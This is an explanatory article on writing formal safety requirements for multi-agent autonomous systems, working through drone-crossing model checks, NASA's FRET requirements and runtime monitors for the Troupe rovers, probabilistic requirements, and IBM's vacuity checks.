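# Specifying safety requirements for multi-agent autonomous systems, and what formal verification then proves

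## From a mission requirement to a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise description of what it should do. Engineers first applied it to computer hardware and programs, and researchers now also apply it to autonomous systems such as pilotless aircraft, driverless cars, mobile robots and software agents. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision. A multi-agent system contains several such decision-makers, which may exchange messages or affect one another through their shared surroundings.

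Formal verification proves that a mathematical description of a machine, rather than the machine itself, satisfies a formula. How much safety the proof provides depends on whether the description matches the world and whether the formula expresses what people wanted. To see how this can go wrong, suppose an operator wants to send out two delivery drones and asks that they "keep apart and deliver their parcels".

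### From the sentence to a formula

The operator's sentence is a requirement, a statement in ordinary language of what a system must or must not do. Before anyone can prove that the system meets it, someone has to decide which facts to observe. In *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) start from atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at any moment and do not break down into simpler ones ("the robot is in the lab"). The drones need three atomic propositions. *Apart* is true when the distance between them is at least *d*. *Delivered₁* and *delivered₂* are true when drones 1 and 2, respectively, are at their drop points.

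Here *d* is 10 metres to keep the arithmetic easy; a real operator would calculate it from braking distance, wind and position error. "Delivered" is harder to define than it looks. *Trajectory Optimization for UAV-Based Medical Delivery with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2025) counts a hospital as served if the aircraft comes within a set tolerance of the delivery point at least once during a time window. An aircraft that passes within that tolerance at full speed with the cargo still on board satisfies the formula, though probably nobody wants such a flight.

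Temporal logic supplies operators for time. G *p* means that *p* holds always, at every moment from now on. F *p* means that *p* holds eventually, now or at some later moment. With ∧ for "and", the requirement becomes

G *apart* ∧ F *delivered₁* ∧ F *delivered₂*

A property is a requirement rewritten as a formula with an exact meaning. Its temporal operators can carry time bounds, so F[0,12] *delivered₁* means that drone 1 delivers within 12 seconds. Operators can also be nested, as in GF *p*, which means that *p* keeps recurring forever and suits a patrol requirement.

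Experts also make mistakes at this stage. In a worked example, Tumova and colleagues want a robot to patrol a building and avoid an epoxy floor. They write the avoidance requirement as ¬G *epoxy*, where ¬ means "not". Read literally, this requires only that the robot be off epoxy at some moment. A robot that starts on any other floor satisfies it immediately and may then drive on epoxy forever. The correct formula is G ¬*epoxy*, which requires the robot to be off epoxy at every moment.

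The closest published example to the drone case also has a mismatch between its wording and its formula. Pant, Yin and colleagues (2020), in *Co-design of Control and Planning for Multi-rotor UAVs with Signal Temporal Logic*, plan flights for two simulated quadrotors that must reach a goal within 8 seconds, stay out of a no-fly zone and keep 0.2 metres apart. They describe that separation as "along every axis of motion", but their formula only requires the largest of the three coordinate differences to be at least 0.2 metres. Two drones 50 metres apart at the same height therefore satisfy the formula but violate the written requirement. The formula is surely what they intended, and the wording is wrong.

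### Why "keep apart" is not enough

If the operator had asked only for G *apart*, two drones that never took off would satisfy it, provided their pads were 10 metres apart. More generally, code that does nothing satisfies every safety specification, as Lampson (2020) points out in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*.

Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. If the drones violate the safety property G *apart*, a recording up to the moment of violation proves it. No finite recording can refute the liveness property F *delivered₁*, because the parcel might still arrive later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, formally defined liveness and showed that every property is the intersection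 of a safety property and a liveness property, either of which may be trivial.

Adding F *delivered₁* ∧ F *delivered₂* excludes the parked drones. The requirement is still weak, because a parcel that arrives next year satisfies it. Lampson notes that people usually care about getting a result within a stated time. Adding a deadline turns the liveness property into a safety property, because after 12 seconds without a delivery, F[0,12] *delivered₁* is false and stays false. Parked drones violate this requirement too, because the deadline applies whether or not they take off.

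### The model and the check

The formula is checked against a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings that stands in for the real thing. In this example, two drones fly straight routes that cross at right angles. Each route has five cells, 10 metres apart and numbered 0 to 4, with the crossing at cell 2 and the drop point at cell 4. In each 2-second step, both drones act at once, each either flying to its next cell or hovering. The only rule is that a drone hovers if the other drone occupies its next cell. Each drone has five possible positions, so the model has 25 states. Only the state with both drones in the crossing violates *apart*.

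Model checking is an automatic, exhaustive check that every possible run of a model satisfies a property. The usual notation is M ⊨ P, "model M satisfies property P". Rozier (2016), in *Specification*, describes how a tool decides it. The tool negates P, combines the result with M, and searches for a run of M on which P is false. If no such run exists, M satisfies P. If one does, the tool prints it, and that run is a counterexample. For the drones it is short:

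| Time | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | cell 0 | cell 0 | 28.3 m |
| 2 s | cell 1 | cell 1 | 14.1 m |
| 4 s | cell 2, the crossing | cell 2, the crossing | 0 m |

At 2 seconds each drone finds the crossing empty, so the rule lets both of them in. Someone then has to work out whether this run reveals a bad rule or a timing error in the model, since real drones may never enter at the same instant.

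Whether the same rule satisfies the same property depends on when the drones act. In Lamport's model of parallel programs, each step consists of choosing one process arbitrarily and letting it act alone. If the drones act one at a time in this way, the rule is safe. They could then reach the crash state only from a state with one drone already in the crossing and the other just before it, and there the rule makes the second drone hover.

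The drones can still move simultaneously if a second rule forbids drone 2 from entering the crossing while drone 1 is in cell 1. The drones could reach the crash state from only three other states. When both are in cell 1, the new rule makes drone 2 wait. When either drone is in the crossing and the other is in cell 1, the original rule stops the one in cell 1. G *apart* therefore holds on every run, and the model is small enough for a reader to confirm this without a tool.

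If a gust can hold a drone in place for a step, at any time and any number of times, the model now branches, with many possible futures from each state. Branching-time logics add two symbols, A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path". AG *apart* still holds. EF *delivered₂* also holds, because the parcel arrives if there are no gusts. AF *delivered₂* fails, and the counterexample is an infinite run in which gusts hold drone 1 in cell 1 forever while drone 2 gives way.

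The engineers can respond by adding an assumption, for instance that a drone the rules allow to move always moves eventually. Lamport similarly had to exclude runs that always pick the same process before he could prove liveness, though his safety proofs held even with those runs included. Under the engineers' assumption, AF *delivered₂* holds, but it sets no deadline. In still air, drone 2 waits two steps and delivers after 12 seconds. A single gust that holds drone 1 in cell 1 at the wrong moment delays delivery to 14 seconds, so a 12-second deadline that holds in a model without wind fails once the model includes one gust.

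### What several agents add

Some properties concern one drone (*delivered₁*), some concern a pair (*apart*), and others make sense only for the group. *STL-GO* (2025), which extends temporal logic with operators for networks of agents, gives an example with all three, in which a swarm surveys a city. A program checks the status of each drone separately, then whether all the drones keep a safe distance from each other, and then whether the drones within a mile of a chosen drone can sense it or communicate with it. That last condition can't be checked by inspecting drones individually, because it depends on who is near whom and which links exist at the time.

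From drone 2's position, drone 1 is part of the environment. Its safety rests on an assumption about drone 1, namely that drone 1 never enters an occupied cell, and drone 1 has to supply the matching guarantee. Looking back on the 1977 work, Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, describes the extra burden this puts on a proof. With a single process it is enough to show that each step leads to a correct state. With several, the proof must also show that a step by one process leaves intact whatever the others rely on, a condition now known as interference freedom. If another company's aircraft takes the place of drone 1, with other rules, the proof for drone 2 lapses even though nobody has touched drone 2. (A stricter demand is that some controller can meet the property whatever its environment does; logicians call such a specification realizable.)

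A result for two drones may not hold for three. For example, a third drone could climb vertically through the same crossing, so that each pair has the same geometry as before, with the priorities arranged in a circle: drone 2 gives way to drone 1, drone 3 to drone 2, and drone 1 to drone 3. Any two of these drones, flying without the third, get through and deliver, so every pairwise check passes. But when all three fly together, each reaches its cell just before the crossing after one step, and they then wait for each other forever without delivering anything.

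Checking the whole group takes more computation. Ten drones on five-cell routes form 45 pairs, but their joint model has 5¹⁰ states, almost ten million, even without wind or batteries. If all the agents follow identical rules, a tool can count how many are in each state instead of tracking each one. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) notes that this method works only for groups of identical robots, so it does not apply to drones with different priorities.

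Most researchers nevertheless use model checking. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 and found it in 130. Another 24 used runtime verification, in which a program called a runtime monitor checks a property while the system operates, and 18 used theorem proving, which derives the property by logical deduction and need not enumerate states. In 31 papers the researchers combined methods. The drone example pairs a state machine for the system with temporal logic for the property, which is also the usual pairing. In the review, 117 papers described the system by states and transitions, and 90 wrote the properties in temporal logic, with another 21 using a probabilistic version. Luckcuck and colleagues had found the same pairing in their smaller, earlier survey. The ranking of methods deserves some caution,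 because Azaiez and colleagues searched for model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving by name and warn that this may have favoured them over other methods.

### Property, model and assumptions

A correct proof can miss the operator's meaning in three places. The hospital flight that never stops comes from a fault in the property. A fault in the model can arise if the designers save time by letting drone 2 enter the crossing during the same step in which drone 1 leaves it. The drones are 10 metres apart before and after the step, so the checker reports that G *apart* holds, but halfway through the step they are only 7.1 metres apart. The model has no states between steps, so no search of it can find this. Pant and colleagues avoid this problem by planning trajectories that satisfy the formula in continuous time.

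Their planner uses a simplified model of motion, and aircraft do not fly exactly as planned. They therefore compute how far a drone under their controller can stray from its planned path, and require the plan to satisfy the formula with enough margin to cover that deviation. If each delivery drone can stray by 1 metre, two drones can be 2 metres closer than planned, so the plan must keep them 12 metres apart to guarantee 10. The repaired rule fails this requirement, because a drone waiting in cell 1 is only 10 metres from a drone in the crossing. The designers would have to keep the neighbouring cells clear too.

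Assumptions are the easiest to overlook, since some of them are never written down. The rules for the drones assume that each drone always has the other's current position. The model doesn't include the radio link or sensor that would provide it, so no counterexample can involve a failure of either. Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between design-time models of the environment and the real world, and describes the operating environment as arguably the biggest external challenge.

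Engineers distinguish verification, which checks the model against the properties, from validation, which checks whether the model and the properties express what people meant. Luckcuck cites the software engineer Barry Boehm, who informally phrased verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

Model checkers can help with part of the validation. Rozier recommends a separate set of properties used only to test the model. For the drones, one would be EF (*drone 1 is in the crossing*). If a typing error had left both drones stuck in cell 0, G *apart* would pass and this check would fail. Rozier also advises checking, before any model exists, that each formula can be true, that its negation can be true, and that all the formulas can be true together. Another check detects vacuous satisfaction, where a property holds although part of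 it doesn't affect the result. None of these checks would catch the problem with the hospital flight formula, which is consistent and has a trigger that does occur, so someone has to find it by reading the formula.

Most of the labour goes into preparing the inputs. Rozier reports that for an automated air traffic control system, the inputs took over 100 person-hours to create and the model checking took less than 10 hours to run. A follow-on study of a more complex version needed over 1,000 person-hours of preparation for 1,620 checks, which averaged about five minutes each, or about 135 hours of computing in total. Structured English, a restricted form of English that a tool can translate into temporal logic, is one way to make the inputs easier to write.

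## A fleet of mapping rovers: writing requirements in structured English

Troupe is a project at NASA's Ames Research Center to build a fleet of rovers that map unknown terrain. Each rover maps the free space and obstacles in a different area and shares its map with the others. In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues follow one hazard in this fleet from a diagram to monitoring programs that run on a rover.

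### From a hazard to five requirements

The hazard is that a rover estimates its own position incorrectly. It may then hit an obstacle, or stop and wait for a reliable position estimate. Since the rovers share their maps, the error would presumably also put obstacles in the wrong place on the other rovers' maps.

Sljivo and colleagues draw this as a bow-tie diagram, with the hazard in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and safeguards along the lines between them. The rover's position sensor is noisy, so the first safeguard is a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines successive noisy readings into a better estimate. The diagram also shows what can defeat a safeguard. A few wildly wrong readings can corrupt the filter's estimate, and the team had seen two kinds. Some are extreme enough for a fixed threshold to catch, while others can be detected only by checking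 them against the rover's speed, heading and pattern of movement. The designers added a safeguard against each kind and initially estimated that each would stop 99% of the bad readings.

From the safeguards they wrote requirements, including these five (shortened here). LOCIO is the program that works out the rover's position.

- **L5-LOC-001:** The runtime monitor raises an "invalid location" flag when it detects invalid changes of location.
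- **L5-LOC-002:** LOCIO watches for impossible changes of value and raises an "invalid location" flag.
- **L5-LOC-003:** LOCIO discards out-of-bounds positions before it publishes its result.
- **L5-LOC-004:** The runtime monitor raises a flag if position quality stays critical for more than a second.
- **L5-LOC-005:** LOCIO's average position includes only values without the "invalid location" flag.

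The last of these requirements, L5-LOC-005, allows LOCIO to average in a wildly wrong reading if it hasn't been flagged. The average is therefore only as reliable as the flagging under L5-LOC-001 and L5-LOC-002, and neither defines what counts as an invalid or impossible change.

### Six fields and a formula

The team wrote its requirements in FRETISH, the restricted English used by NASA's open-source Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET). A FRETISH sentence has up to six fields in a fixed order. With variable names shortened, requirement L5-LOC-004 becomes "whenever *critical* LOCIO shall within 1 seconds satisfy *low*".

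| Field | What the author puts there | In L5-LOC-004 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The mode or period in which the requirement applies | Empty, so the whole run |
| Condition | What brings the requirement into force | whenever *critical* |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | LOCIO |
| Shall | Always the same word | shall |
| Timing | When the response must hold | within 1 seconds |
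| Response | What must then be true | satisfy *low* |

Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory.

FRET assembles the formula field by field, in a procedure that Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, set out in full. The timing and response give F[0,1] *low*. The word "whenever" puts this under a condition that applies at every moment. An empty scope adds nothing, so the result is

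G (*critical* → F[0,1] *low*)

where → means "if … then". This one is easy to write by hand. A sentence with a scope can need a formula many lines long, and there the tool saves its users a lot of mistakes.

The choice of conditional word affects a requirement's meaning more than an English speaker would expect. With "upon", "when" or "if", the requirement takes effect only at the moment the condition becomes true, or at the start if it is already true. With "whenever", it applies at every moment the condition is true.

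FRET has a simulator to help requirement authors notice such differences. It shows each variable as a row across time, and the author switches values on and off. The bottom row turns green if the requirement holds on that run and red if it fails. Sljivo and colleagues show one run that satisfies L5-LOC-004 and one that violates it. The simulator checks only the runs the author enters, so it helps to include edge cases.

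### Three meanings of "low"

The English and FRETISH versions of L5-LOC-004 require different things. In the English, the monitor must raise a flag if the quality "remains critical and does not become low for more than 1 seconds". In the FRETISH, LOCIO must get the quality back to *low*, and the formula doesn't mention a flag. LOCIO probably can't guarantee that, since the quality depends on the sensor. The formula can still serve as an alarm condition, with the monitor reporting each violation, but only if it fails on exactly the runs where the English requires a flag.

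Suppose a rover's position quality turns critical and half a second later becomes good, without passing through low. The English version requires no flag, because the quality did not stay critical. Whether the formula holds depends on what *low* means. Sljivo and colleagues name three levels (critical, low and good) but give no thresholds, and *low* can be defined in at least three ways. In the table, the rover stays at the last level named.

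| Meaning of *low* | Stays critical for 5 s | Critical, low after 0.5 s | Critical, good after 0.5 s | Never critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between critical and good | fails | holds | fails | holds |
| Low or better | fails | holds | holds | holds |
| Low or worse | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| **English version** | flag | no flag | no flag | no flag |

Only "low or better" matches the English on all four runs. With "between critical and good", the monitor raises a false alarm when a rover recovers above that range. "Low or worse" is dangerous because a critical rover also counts as low, so the formula can never fail.

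Changing the response to "satisfy *not critical*" removes the question. The formula becomes G (*critical* → F[0,1] ¬*critical*), which agrees with the English on all four runs and doesn't mention *low*.

### The monitors and the one-rover test

Sljivo and colleagues generated monitors with Ogma and Copilot, and separately with R2U2. Ogma takes the formalised requirements and a list of which message on the rover's internal network carries each variable, and produces a monitoring application. Copilot supplies the core of that application by compiling a specification into C code that runs in predictable time and bounded memory. It also has a verifier that proves the C code matches the specification. R2U2 reads the rover's messages once a second and needs no changes to the rest of the software. Both kinds of monitor send their results to the ground station, so operators can keep checking the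 estimates behind the safety argument, such as the 99%.

For the test, the team left one rover on a table for a minute, moved it around, took it off the table and put it back, and finally moved it away quickly for about 20 seconds. As the team expected, the Copilot monitor for invalid locations counted violations when the position and speed estimates were unreasonable.

The test is decent evidence for the invalid-location monitor but almost none for the quality monitor. Position quality sometimes fell below the 70% that the team treats as optimal, but it never became low or critical, so R2U2 reported no violation of L5-LOC-004 after start-up. This is the "never critical" column of the table, in which the formula holds vacuously under every definition of *low*.

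It does help settle what *low* means, though. R2U2 reported a violation during start-up, perhaps because the quality value was still zero before the first proper reading. No violation is possible if *low* means "low or worse", so that definition is ruled out. The statement that quality never reached the low level makes little sense if good quality also counts as low. The most likely definition is "between critical and good", under which the monitor would wrongly report a violation when a rover recovers straight to good.

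Taking readings only once a second also means R2U2 can miss a critical state that the English version requires it to flag. At that rate, "within 1 second" covers two readings, the current one and the next. If quality is critical from 0.1 to 1.9 seconds and low before and after, the readings at 0, 1 and 2 seconds are low, critical and low. R2U2 reports nothing, although the rover was in a critical state for 1.8 seconds.

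### From one rover to the fleet

All five requirements concern a single rover. They don't cover the shared map or what the other rovers should do when one raises a flag. Troupe may well have fleet requirements elsewhere, since these five address only one hazard in one component. Even if every rover flags its own bad positions, a rover could still rely on a map drawn from one if nothing acts on the flag.

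Fleet requirements are awkward to write in FRETISH because the language has no quantifiers, the logical counterparts of "every" and "some". In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) worked around this for an aircraft engine controller by using a naming convention to stand for all the sensors. For an inspection rover, they had to add quantifiers by hand after the automatic translation.

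Kempa, Cramer and Frank (2022), in *Swarm Mentality*, start from the other end. They write one property for a whole swarm and have a tool derive a monitor for each member. Their example is a NASA mission of four spacecraft that listen to GPS signals in order to study the ionosphere. The requirement is that at least one spacecraft should monitor every visible GPS signal. For each signal, the swarm property is

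F[0,5] (*visible* → *assigned*)

The five time steps allow for delays in the network. The tool then expands the property for the individual spacecraft. With ∨ for "or", *vis₁* for "spacecraft 1 sees the signal" and *asn₁* for "spacecraft 1 has the job of monitoring it", the part in brackets becomes

(*vis₁* ∨ *vis₂* ∨ *vis₃* ∨ *vis₄*) → (*asn₁* ∨ *asn₂* ∨ *asn₃* ∨ *asn₄*)

Each spacecraft has its own values and receives the rest by radio. If a message is late, the spacecraft uses the last value it received, so two spacecraft can reach different results about whether the swarm complies. Kempa and colleagues suggest giving messages an expiry time to limit this.

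The expanded formula can also hold when no spacecraft is monitoring a signal, for example if only spacecraft 1 can see the signal and only spacecraft 4 is assigned to monitor it. The planning software may never make such an assignment, but then the result relies on an assumption that is missing from the formula. Pairing the terms, as in (*vis₁* ∧ *asn₁*) ∨ (*vis₂* ∧ *asn₂*) and so on, would remove the need for that assumption.

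In a simulation with real GPS data, the swarm covered 93.31% of the visible signals on average but met the specification only 81.99% of the time. The second figure is lower because a single missed signal violates a property about all of them. The spacecraft could also give up some coverage for a better look at interesting features, so a violation was not necessarily a fault.

Two additions to the language would suit Troupe. One expresses thresholds across the group, such as a battery charge above 80% in at least 75% of the swarm. The other lets members outvote another member's report about itself, which would help when a rover misjudges its position, since its neighbours could be better placed to notice the error. There is little flight experience to draw on. Adams, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Agent Swarm State of the Art Report* that very few swarm missions have flown, counting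 as a swarm only a group of spacecraft that coordinate and make decisions jointly without outside control.

### What formalisation exposed in other projects

The best counts of how many requirements can be written in structured English and verified come from ten problems that Lockheed Martin published to test verification tools. Each pairs a model of a flight-control or vehicle-management function with a list of requirements in plain English. In *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues expressed 69 of the 74 requirements in FRETISH and ran a model checker on 64. It proved 23, found counterexamples to 23 and reached no result on 18.

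Of the five requirements they did not express, one was trivial, one fell outside the model, and two were so unclear that even the team's control engineer could not interpret them. The fifth had a condition that must persist for ten seconds, which FRETISH could not express. The phrase "remains critical for more than a second" in L5-LOC-004 has the same form, which may be why the Troupe team rewrote that requirement as a deadline for recovery.

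One autopilot requirement went through four versions. When the pilot engages "roll hold" with the aircraft banked at more than 30 degrees, the autopilot should set its reference angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. The first version began with "if", and the simulator showed that it applied only at the moment the condition became true. The second applied whenever the condition was true, but it hid the moment of engagement inside a variable. The third used the scope field to specify "at the start of roll-hold mode", which was what Mavridou and colleagues meant. The model checker then found a run in which the aircraft was banked at −90 degrees and the reference was 0 instead of −30, because the model used the roll angle from the previous step.

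Their fourth version requires the reference to equal that earlier angle, and the model checker proved it. But this version describes what the model does and no longer contains the 30-degree limit. An aircraft banked at 79 degrees just before engagement and 80 degrees at engagement would have to hold 79 degrees. Mavridou and colleagues blame the model and still list the requirement as violated. Someone who saw only the fourth version and the word "valid" would wrongly think the model met the original requirement.

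Another pair of requirements conflicted. An autopilot in its transition state had to switch to standby when the pilot was in control, and to nominal when the system was supported and the sensor data were good. Both conditions could be true at once, and neither requirement had a stated priority. Adding "and the pilot is not in control" to the second requirement resolved the conflict, and the model then satisfied the revised requirement.

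A set of requirements can also permit too much. Pressburger, Katis and colleagues, in *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, specified an electric aircraft that takes off on lifting rotors and cruises on its wings. Their first draft stated when the aircraft must change from one flight mode to the next, but not that it must otherwise stay in its current mode. FRET found the draft realizable, meaning that some system could meet it, and printed a run in which the aircraft switched at 120 knots from flying on its wings to flying on rotors alone, skipping two intermediate modes. To fix this under-specification, the team added a "stay" requirement for each mode.

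Later they added wind of up to 30 knots and expected the tool to report that the aircraft could no longer slow down enough to hover. It reported that the aircraft still could, but in the example run the airspeed had gone negative, so the aircraft was flying backwards. Both answers were correct, but the team learned something only by looking at the example runs. The FRET developers have since added a display of such runs to the tool.

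Pressburger and colleagues also found that their monitors kept reporting violations that had ended. FRET gave Copilot formulas about the past, in effect "the wind has always been below 30 knots". One gust makes that formula permanently false, so the monitor reports a violation until someone presses a reset button, even if the wind has dropped. A monitor of this kind for L5-LOC-004 would have reported a violation from start-up until the end of the Troupe test.

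The 2025 review by Farrell and colleagues covers four projects in which they used FRET. The last column of the table gives the number of requirements with the timing "eventually", which is also FRET's default when the timing field is empty.

| Project | Starting point | In FRETISH | Timed "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft engine controller | 14 requirements, 20 test cases | 42 | 14 |
| Lung ventilator | 142 requirements | 121 | 22 |
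| Inspection rover | 28 requirements from a hazard analysis | 28 | 13 |
| Robot arm for grasping space debris | an almost finished system | 20 | 17 |

The engine controller's set of requirements tripled because the team added 28 after asking the engineers what they meant and reading their test cases. The team found bugs in the robot arm's requirements when it ran monitors in simulation and on the physical test bed.

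Sixty-six of the 211 FRETISH requirements have no deadline. This is fine for "grasp the target" in a first draft, but more worrying in one of the engine examples, where the controller "shall satisfy" its control objectives if sensors fail while it is following the pilot's commands. Because the timing field is empty, an engine that regains control an hour later complies, although most engineers would probably read the requirement as "continue to satisfy".

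A requirement for the robot arm, that the spacecraft's position must never equal the target's, has a different weakness. If "position" means a single point on each body, the two can collide with their centres a metre apart without violating the requirement.

### Requirements with probabilities

Some requirements need a probability, which ordinary FRETISH has no field for. The designers of Troupe, for example, expected their safeguards to catch 99% of bad readings. An extension that Mavridou and colleagues published in December 2025, motivated partly by Troupe, adds a seventh field for probability and a "whenever" condition. These additions raise the number of sentence patterns from 160 to 560.

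The new field produces the operator P. For example, P>0.99[F *detected*] means that the probability of eventual detection is above 0.99. The hard part was where to put the field in the sentence. Suppose a runway detector must report any intrusion with a probability above 98%, intrusions occur on 1% of landings, and the detector never works. If the probability covers the whole sentence, the requirement holds, because on 99% of landings there is nothing to detect. Mavridou and colleagues therefore put the field directly before the timing, where it covers only the response. "Whenever there is an intrusion, the detector shall with probability > 0.98 within 10 ticks detect it" becomes

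P≥1[G (*intrusion* → P>0.98[F[0,10] *detected*])]

and the useless detector fails.

They tested the translation on more than 7,000 randomly generated models, working out the expected answer separately for each. This caught an error in their formulas. A requirement that applies "in take-off mode" should bind even if the mode never ends, but their first version dropped it in that case. The faulty and correct versions differed by a single keyword, and the researchers had missed the error despite being experienced logicians.

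The extended language could express 334 of 391 requirements. The full set had 370 requirements from the literature and public collections and 21 from the aerospace company RTX. Many of the 57 that the language could not express needed a feature that ordinary FRETISH also lacks, such as a time window that starts in the future ("between 0.5 and 2 time units").

For Troupe, an engineer could now write that LOCIO shall discard a bad reading with a probability of at least 0.99. To check this requirement, the engineer needs a model that includes the probability of catching a bad reading. If that probability is the designers' own estimate of 99%, the proof only repeats their estimate, and evidence that LOCIO meets the requirement has to come from the monitors.

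Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours going over the 21 RTX requirements with the company. Even so, in one entry of their published table, the English version requires a runway detector to work with a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the FRETISH and the formula both give 0.9999. A detector that misses 49 out of 50 intrusions would meet the English version. They clearly meant 0.9999, since a neighbouring entry gives the figure as 99.99%. FRET could not have caught the mistake, because it stores the original English as a comment and builds the formula from the FRETISH alone.

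## Properties that hold for the wrong reason: IBM's hardware checks

The quality monitor on the Troupe rover reported no violation after start-up because the position quality never became critical. Similarly, a model checker can pass a property vacuously, for example because the condition it covers never occurs. In the 1990s Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh, at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. They added that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment, meaning the part of the model that supplies the inputs. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, quote both observations as evidence that vacuous passes are a serious problem in practice.

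The 20% figure is one laboratory's rule of thumb for hardware, and it applies to first runs, before engineers have corrected their early mistakes. The rate for aircraft or robots could be quite different.

In the simplest case, a chip must acknowledge every request, which is written G (*request* → F *acknowledge*). If the modelled environment never sends a request, the property holds for every chip, including one that cannot acknowledge anything. Beatty and Bryant had described this in 1994 as "antecedent failure", the antecedent being the "if" part of the formula. This problem is easy to overlook. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi point out in *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* that most tools print a counterexample when a property fails but give no further information when it holds.

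### Replacing part of the formula

The IBM team extended the idea from the "if" part to any subformula (a part of a formula that is itself a formula). A property holds vacuously in a model if one of its subformulas could be replaced by any other formula without changing the result.

There are infinitely many possible replacements, but if the subformula occurs only once, checking one is enough. That replacement is either "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy, because a property that holds under the hardest replacement holds under all the others. The choice depends on the number of negations above the subformula, with *a* → *b* read as ¬*a* ∨ *b*. If the number is even, the property is easiest to satisfy when the subformula is true, so the hardest replacement is "false". If the number is odd, the hardest replacement is "true".

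In the chip example, F *acknowledge* is under no negations, so the replacement is "false". The property becomes G (*request* → false), which is the same as G ¬*request*. If the model checker also passes this stronger property, no request ever occurs and the original result was vacuous.

If the stronger property fails, the tool prints a counterexample, here a run containing a request. The original property holds on every run, so the chip acknowledges the request in this one. The IBM team called such a run an interesting witness. Engineers can read this example of the property holding to see whether the chip behaves as they intended.

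Each replacement requires one more model-checking run. Only the smallest subformulas need testing, because if a larger one can be replaced by anything, so can every part of it. A property with two atomic propositions, each occurring once, therefore needs two extra runs. In the larger of the air traffic studies that Rozier describes, two extra runs per check would add about 270 hours of computing if they took as long as the original checks. That is acceptable given the time people spent preparing the inputs.

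The IBM algorithm worked for a restricted set of properties. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi write that Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to more expressive logics and argued for examining formulas in finer detail, but left open whether the extra detail was practical or useful. Some current tools include a basic vacuity check. Certora describes an optional one in *Rule Sanity Checks*, part of the manual for its commercial verification tool, and recommends starting with it because the more advanced checks also flag some correct rules.

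### Two drones at a crossing

The two delivery drones show what each replacement can find. In still air, with the repaired rules, they have only one possible run:

| Time | Drone 1 | Drone 2 | Drone 2's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | cell 0 | cell 0 | moves |
| 2 s | cell 1 | cell 1 | hovers |
| 4 s | cell 2, the crossing | cell 1 | hovers |
| 6 s | cell 3 | cell 1 | moves |
| 8 s | cell 4, delivered | cell 2, the crossing | moves |
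| 10 s | cell 4 | cell 3 | moves |
| 12 s | cell 4 | cell 4, delivered | hovers from now on |

Let *conflict* be true when both drones are in cell 1, each about to enter the crossing, and let *yield* be true when drone 2 hovers. The operator wants drone 2 to give way, so the engineers write

G (*conflict* → F *yield*)

The property passes the model checker. Replacing F *yield* with "false" gives G ¬*conflict*, which fails at 2 seconds, when the drones meet. The interesting witness is the run in the table, in which they meet and drone 2 hovers. The property looks sound so far.

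Replacing *conflict* with "true" gives GF *yield*, which requires drone 2 to hover infinitely often. This stronger property passes because drone 2 hovers at its drop point for the rest of the run, so the original property is vacuous. It would hold even if drone 2 had flown straight into the crossing at 2 seconds, since hovering after delivery would still count as yielding. The engineers can fix this by making *yield* true only when drone 2 hovers in cell 1. GF *yield* then fails because drone 2 leaves cell 1 and never returns, so the original property is no longer vacuous.

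If G ¬*conflict* had passed instead, the model would never have tested whether drone 2 yields. Each of IBM's three causes could produce that result:

- **Design:** a fault keeps drone 2 on its pad.
- **Specification:** the engineers define *conflict* as both drones being in the crossing, which the rules already prevent.
- **Environment:** the modelled launch schedule sends drone 2 out only after drone 1 has delivered.

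Some vacuous passes are harmless. Suppose the engineers add an emergency property saying that if both drones are in the crossing at once, they eventually land. It passes vacuously because the drones are never in the crossing together, which is what the engineers wanted. Ben-David and Kupferman acknowledge in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find many vacuity results highly informative but regard others as meaningless. Ben-David was one of the four IBM researchers, so this is a retreat from the claim that a vacuous pass always reveals a real problem.

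### Three drones

With three drones, each pair needs its own property and vacuity checks. Suppose the model launches drone 3 only after the other two have delivered. The checks then return a proper witness for the property on drones 1 and 2, and report that the two properties involving drone 3 pass vacuously.

An engineer might instead keep a single formula and redefine its terms, so that *conflict* means "at least two drones are in cell 1 of their routes" and *yield* means "at least one drone is hovering in cell 1". Both checks then raise no alarm, because drones 1 and 2 are enough to supply the witness, and the engineer doesn't learn that drone 3 never met another drone. Using a separate property for each pair is safer but needs more computing. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so two extra runs per pair add 90 runs, each on the joint model of all ten.

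The vacuity checks can also reveal an unexpected fault. When the priorities are circular, all three drones reach cell 1 together and wait forever. Each pair satisfies its property, since there is a conflict and the correct drone hovers. But the stronger property GF *yield* also passes for every pair, because the drones never stop waiting. An engineer who investigates why it passes will find the deadlock.

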